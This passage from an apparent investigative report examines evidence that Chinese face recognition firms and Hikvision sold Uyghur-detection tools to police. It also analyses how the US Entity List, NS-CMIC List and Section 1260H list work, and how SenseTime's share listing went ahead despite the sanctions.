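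The case against these two therefore rests largely on Mozur's five insiders and on the databases and advertising that the Times reviewed. Outsiders can't check it as they can the case against Megvii, though that doesn't make it weak. The lack of documents may also be partly luck, since IPVM found much of its material on companies' own websites, and a company that was more careful about what it put online would have left less to find. Huawei, Dahua and Hikvision all took pages or files down once IPVM asked about them or published.

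### Hikvision

There is better evidence that Hikvision sold Uyghur detection than that any of the four software companies did. In November 2019 IPVM found that Hikvision's Chinese website listed a camera whose product description explicitly included identifying Uyghurs. According to Asher-Schapiro, Hikvision told Reuters that year that it "takes global human rights very seriously" and that shops and traffic authorities also used its technology. Neither statement explains why a camera needed to recognise Uyghurs.

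According to the title of an IPVM article that Healy lists, Hikvision had admitted by June 2020 that it offered minority recognition and claimed to have cancelled it. But the Hainan contract of December 2022 still included Uyghur detection. Either someone had copied an old specification, or Hikvision was still selling the feature.

Hikvision has also claimed that it neither controls nor knows how its technology is used in Xinjiang. This is hard to accept, because it signed multi-year contracts there to build, finance and run surveillance systems. One, worth $46 million, called for face recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques in Moyu County. Another, in Pishan County, included a surveillance system for a re-education camp and was due to run until 2040.

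The company also advertised jobs labelling images at a "Hikvision Xinjiang Research Institute", on a paramilitary police base in the regional capital, Urumqi. Applicants had to be Han. When IPVM asked about the advertisements, Hikvision deleted them and said that the institute did not exist. Healy found it unclear what the work was for. A company could use labelled images to train a Uyghur detector or almost any other image-recognition system.

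### Beijing's denials

In December 2020, China's Foreign Ministry called IPVM's report on the Huawei test "purely slander" in a fax to CNBC. But Huawei had already accepted that the document was real by calling it "simply a test."

The ministry also argued that face recognition in public places was "not targeting any particular ethnic groups". The Chinese embassy in Washington said much the same in January 2021 about cameras in Xinjiang. This is true in the sense that the cameras record everyone who passes.

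But the tenders show that some authorities wanted to label the people in the pictures by ethnicity. A project in Gansu required "automatic labeling of captured faces", including by "ethnicity (Han and Uyghur)", according to Healy. The court's tender in Yulin used the same two groups. Yulin is in Guangxi, which is across the country from Xinjiang and whose largest minority by far is the Zhuang. A system for collecting neutral population statistics there would have started with the Zhuang, so it is hard to see what the label was for except finding Uyghurs. The tenders don't contradict the embassy's statement, but only because the statement was about Xinjiang and the projects that IPVM listed were all elsewhere.

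The Foreign Ministry added that China "doesn't go any further than countries in America and Europe". The skin tone searches in New York and at Northridge give this claim some support, but they did not alert police whenever a member of one ethnic group walked past.

### Where the companies stand in 2026

SenseTime became more dependent on city governments while it was denying a role in repression. Its "Smart City" business, which covers more than policing, grew from 28.6% of revenue in 2018 to 47.6% in the first half of 2021, according to *Risk Factors*. In 2022 the company cut the staff of its city security unit by more than 20% and put more money into smart cars, according to Pandaily's *SenseTime Shrinks Urban Security Unit, Increases Investment in Smart Cars*. By mid-2026 the product news on SenseTime's website included image-generating models and AI for office work.

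The others have also moved into other businesses. Megvii, which is still a private company, signed a deal in 2024 with the carmaker Geely and a district of Chongqing that includes work on smart cars. CloudWalk listed its shares in Shanghai in 2022 and released a large language model the next year. Yitu withdrew its application for a Shanghai listing in 2021, and less is known about its business since then.

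It is unclear whether any of the four still sells to police. Product announcements are a poor guide, because a company can stop advertising police work but keep doing it, and a sale through a reseller may never appear under the developer's name. Chinese police are still buying face recognition, so at least one of the four probably still supplies it. Hikvision is more likely than any of them to be selling to the authorities, given its contracts in Xinjiang and Hainan, but those contracts date from 2022 or earlier and don't establish what it sells now.

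## How the US sanctions work and what they changed

Since the Times report, the US government has put all four vendors on two blacklists and three of them on a third. These lists restrict American sales to the companies, American trading in their shares, and what the Pentagon may buy, but they don't stop a Chinese company from selling Uyghur analytics to Chinese police.

| Company | Entity List (exports) | NS-CMIC List (shares) | Section 1260H list of June 2026 (Pentagon purchases) |
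|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | October 2019 | 10 December 2021 | Named |
| Megvii | October 2019 | 16 December 2021 | Not named |
| Yitu | October 2019 | 16 December 2021 | Named |
| CloudWalk | June 2020 | 16 December 2021 | Named |

### The Entity List

The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list indefinitely.

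The first listings took effect on 9 October 2019, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added 28 entities to its Entity List (*Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang: the regional public security bureau, 18 local bureaus and a police college. The other eight were companies, including SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and Hikvision. The notice gives the same reason for all 28, that they were implicated in abuses against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and presents no evidence against any particular company. In June 2020, the bureau added CloudWalk and SenseNets, whose Xinjiang database had leaked (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020).

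Anyone who wants to send a listed company an item covered by US export rules needs a licence, even for ordinary goods that normally don't need one. The rules also cover some foreign products that contain American technology or software. Officials refuse licences by default for nearly all items, but they decide case by case on a few categories, such as medical products that protect against chemical or biological agents. A licence is needed even when the listed company is only the buyer or a middleman, so it can't legally order goods for somebody else without one.

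Americans may still buy a listed company's products, and the Entity List doesn't stop them from investing in it. The company can keep using the equipment it already has and buy Chinese goods that contain nothing American. Export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download freely, including many standard tools for training neural networks. A company that had already trained a classifier to identify Uyghurs could therefore keep installing it for new police customers, as long as it could get computers to run it.

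### The NS-CMIC List

The US can put a company on the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List (NS-CMIC List) for working in China's surveillance technology sector, or for owning or controlling a firm that does, even if the company has no military customers. Americans may not buy or sell a listed company's publicly traded securities, or funds and derivatives designed to track them. Existing holders have a year to sell. Americans may still do business with the company.

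Unlike the Commerce Department, the Treasury published a finding on each company. The first was on SenseTime, in *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*, published on 10 December 2021. The Treasury cited patent applications by a SenseTime subsidiary in Shenzhen and found that the subsidiary had developed software that could determine a person's ethnicity, "with a particular focus on identifying ethnic Uyghurs".

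The other three followed six days later, in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* (2021). Megvii's software could recognise a person as Uyghur and send the authorities an automated alarm, which matches the "Uyghur alert" in the Huawei test report. CloudWalk had developed software to track Tibetans and Uyghurs and alert the authorities if too many people gathered in one place. Its agreement with Zimbabwe also required the Zimbabwean government to send images to China so that CloudWalk could get better at recognising people by skin pigmentation. Yitu had helped develop face recognition that "looks exclusively for Uyghurs".

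The findings on CloudWalk and Yitu matter most because there is so little other evidence about the two companies. But the Treasury gave no sources, so the findings show only that the US government believed the accusation, or was at least willing to make it officially.

### The Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" every year until the end of 2030. According to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026), a company qualifies if it operates in the United States, directly or indirectly, and either has sufficient ties to the Chinese military or contributes to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of linking civilian industry with defence. Affiliation with China's industry ministry can count as such a contribution.

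The latest list, in the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), names SenseTime, Yitu, CloudWalk and Hikvision. The reasons given for listing them do not mention Uyghurs or surveillance. SenseTime is listed for its indirect affiliation with the agency that oversees state-owned companies and its ties to the industry ministry. CloudWalk is listed partly because the Chinese government designated it a "Little Giant", a label the notice also cites as a reason for listing makers of drones, robots and solar panels. Of the four, the notice describes only Yitu and Hikvision as affiliated with the military.

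Megvii is not on the new list, despite its Uyghur alert. It was presumably not on the January 2025 list either, because it isn't among the ten names the Pentagon removed from that list. The notice doesn't explain the omission, but Megvii may not have had enough business in the United States to qualify.

The list imposes no sanctions by itself, but since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to buy directly from listed companies or sign contracts for goods they produce. A Chinese face recognition company probably loses very little business as a result, although the listing may make other customers and investors more cautious.

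### Whether the report led to the sanctions

Within six months of the Times report, the Commerce Department had listed three of the four vendors and Hikvision. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) pointed out that SenseTime's listing came after the Times had reported that the authorities were using its software to monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang. SenseTime told the Times that it knew of no such profiling. But Mozur's new findings were about policing elsewhere in China, and the 2019 notice cites only abuses in Xinjiang. The police bodies on it are all from Xinjiang, not Sanmenxia, Hangzhou or Fujian. CloudWalk was not listed until eight months later, which would be odd if officials had been working from Mozur's list of suppliers.

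The report's influence is easier to see in the U.S. Treasury's statements of December 2021. Their wording on Yitu closely resembles press descriptions of Mozur's findings. In its 10 December release, which also announced sanctions on two senior Xinjiang officials, the Treasury used similar words for the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the Xinjiang police's data system. Citing "press reporting", it described the platform as technology that "looks exclusively for Uyghurs, based on their appearance" and records their movements.

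That describes the cameras in Mozur's report well but the platform poorly. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that the platform flagged Parida Qabylqai, a Kazakh pharmacist, in February 2018 for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. The platform evidently didn't look only for Uyghurs, and its reason for flagging her had nothing to do with her face.

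The Treasury probably applied a press description of the camera software to the wrong system. If so, officials there had read the Times report or coverage of it. This is an inference from similar wording, and it would explain a sentence or two in the announcements rather than the decision to impose sanctions. No known document shows that the report caused any of the sanctions.

### SenseTime's share sale

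SenseTime issued the prospectus for its Hong Kong share listing on 7 December 2021, three days before the US Treasury sanctioned it. In a notice on 13 December, *Expected Publication of a Supplemental Prospectus and Postponement of the Listing*, the company postponed the listing and promised applicants refunds. It reopened the sale a week later, and its shares began trading on 30 December, 20 days after the sanction.

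SenseTime's *Supplemental Prospectus* explains how this was possible. The Treasury had named a subsidiary, SenseTime Group Limited, but the shares on sale were in its parent, SenseTime Group Inc., which is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. SenseTime's American law firm, Hughes Hubbard & Reed, cited Treasury guidance that the ban applies only to the company named on the list, not to its parent. On this reading, the ban had no practical effect on trading, because the subsidiary had no publicly traded securities and no plans to issue any.

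SenseTime excluded US investors from the sale anyway, because the rules might change. It still found buyers. Lung and Li (2021), in *SenseTime restarts its IPO after securing $512 million from cornerstone investors*, reported that nine investors, including state-backed funds, had committed in advance to buy about two-thirds of the shares on offer. Some earlier backers and two underwriters had dropped out by then, though the prospectus doesn't give their reasons.

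In January 2023 the index provider FTSE Russell, citing a letter from the Treasury, confirmed the lawyers' view that US sanctions did not prohibit Americans from holding SenseTime's shares. The price rose by as much as 21% in a day, according to IPVM's *SenseTime Stock Jumps After Confirmation Not Currently Subject to US Sanctions* (2023). The jump suggests that many investors had been avoiding shares they were legally free to buy. So the sanction had an effect for about a year, mostly by making investors nervous.

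The other three vendors had not listed shares by December 2021 either. CloudWalk listed in Shanghai in 2022 even though the Treasury had named it. Megvii may have lost more, because it gave up on a Hong Kong listing after the export blacklisting and applied in Shanghai, according to The China Project's *SenseTime postpones Hong Kong IPO after more U.S. sanctions* (2021). Biometric Update's *Not smarting from US sanctions, SenseTime says its IPO is on again* says Megvii also had trouble in Hong Kong because regulators there wanted to know more about reports linking it to the repression of Uyghurs, so bad publicity may also have played a part. Yitu's Shanghai application stalled too, but Biometric Update suggested this might have more to do with political problems at Alibaba, which it described as Yitu's parent.

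### The gap for subsidiaries

SenseTime had already used a similar argument about the Entity List. Its 2019 entry read "Sense Time". In June 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the entry to Beijing SenseTime Technology Development Co., Ltd., and kept "Sense Time" as an alias. SenseTime's lawyers concluded that the restrictions covered only the Beijing company. Bloomberg's *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* described the blacklisting as more limited than people had generally understood. The alias makes the entry a little ambiguous, but the lawyers were probably right about this too, because an alias on the list is another name for the same company.

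SenseTime told investors in 2021 that the listing "has not had any material adverse impact" on its business. It had an interest in reassuring them, though misleading investors in a prospectus is risky. Axios described the company as sidestepping the sanctions. The listed Beijing unit owned 68 of the 100 patents that SenseTime considered most important. Between July 2021 and 20 August, the day SenseTime filed its prospectus, the copyright notice on its website changed from Beijing SenseTime to Shanghai SenseTime, which wasn't on the list.

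The copyright notice is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the Shanghai company bought American goods for the Beijing one. Doing so would likely break the law, because an unlisted company may not act as a front for a listed one. SenseTime said it applied export controls across the whole group as a precaution.

In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued the "Affiliates Rule" to close part of this gap. The rule would extend the licence requirement to any company in which listed parties hold a combined stake of at least 50%. The government suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through 10 January 2027.

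Even if the rule took effect, it might do little to restrict SenseTime. According to the sanctions research firm Kharon, it covers companies that a listed party owns but not the listed party's parent companies. It would therefore exclude the Cayman parent, and would cover Shanghai SenseTime only if the Beijing company, alone or with other listed parties, owned at least half of it.

### American technology in Chinese policing

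The best evidence on whether the sanctions cut Chinese police off from American technology comes from the AP investigation, which drew on leaked emails, thousands of procurement documents and more than 100 interviews. Kang found that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance system over 25 years. Nvidia and Intel had worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras until the sanctions. From 2019 the flow of American technology "slowed considerably", which Kang attributes to the sanctions and public outrage over Xinjiang.

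US technology continued to reach Chinese police after the sanctions. Dell and its then subsidiary VMware sold cloud software and storage devices to police, and to bodies that supplied police with data, in Tibet and Xinjiang as late as 2022. In 2025, procurement documents still showed that Nvidia and Intel chips were critical to Chinese policing systems. Contracts to maintain older IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products were widespread, often through third parties. Many of the companies that replied said they complied with export controls. That may well be true, since the Entity List covers police in Xinjiang but not most police forces elsewhere in China, and sanctions experts told Kang that the laws have significant loopholes for general-purpose products. Nvidia said it doesn't make surveillance systems or work with police in China.

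Chinese suppliers have replaced some of the American ones. In October 2024 SenseTime told Nikkei Asia that it was moving towards Chinese chips, and that its Shanghai data centre had equipment from Huawei and Biren Technology. It's hard to attribute this to the Entity List, because Washington also restricts sales of advanced chips to China in general. The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These controls matter much more for training large AI models than for a Uyghur classifier, which Hikvision was already advertising as a feature of a single camera in 2019.

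There is little sign that the sanctions reduced the profiling itself. SenseTime's Xinjiang sales had stopped by 2021, perhaps partly because of the sanctions, but the company had sold its policing business there before the first listing. Hikvision had been on the Entity List for three years by the time of the Hainan contract. The lists may have discouraged other sales that nobody knows about. But Chinese police are the customers for Uyghur analytics, and the sanctions gave police outside Xinjiang no direct reason to stop buying them.

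### The trade war objection

SenseTime has blamed its treatment on geopolitical tension, and the timing gives this claim some support. The first listings came during a trade war between the United States and China, which, Hawkins reports, led to suspicions of an ulterior motive. The history of the Affiliates Rule is stronger evidence, because Washington was evidently willing to trade away tighter enforcement. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) describes the suspension as one of several concessions in trade negotiations, and the government extended the suspension while still seeking a broader deal.

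However, 20 of the 28 entities on the 2019 list were police bodies, which don't compete with American companies. The Treasury's December 2021 release also announced sanctions on a Bangladeshi police unit over killings and disappearances, and Bangladesh is not a technological rival of the United States. Uyghur groups welcomed the 2019 listings. Ziba Murat, a Uyghur American who had not heard from her mother in Xinjiang since 2018, told Hawkins that they were "overdue".

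The US government's motives were probably mixed, but that doesn't affect whether the accusations are true. The objection about motives is strongest against the Section 1260H list, where the Pentagon doesn't claim to be acting on behalf of Uyghurs.
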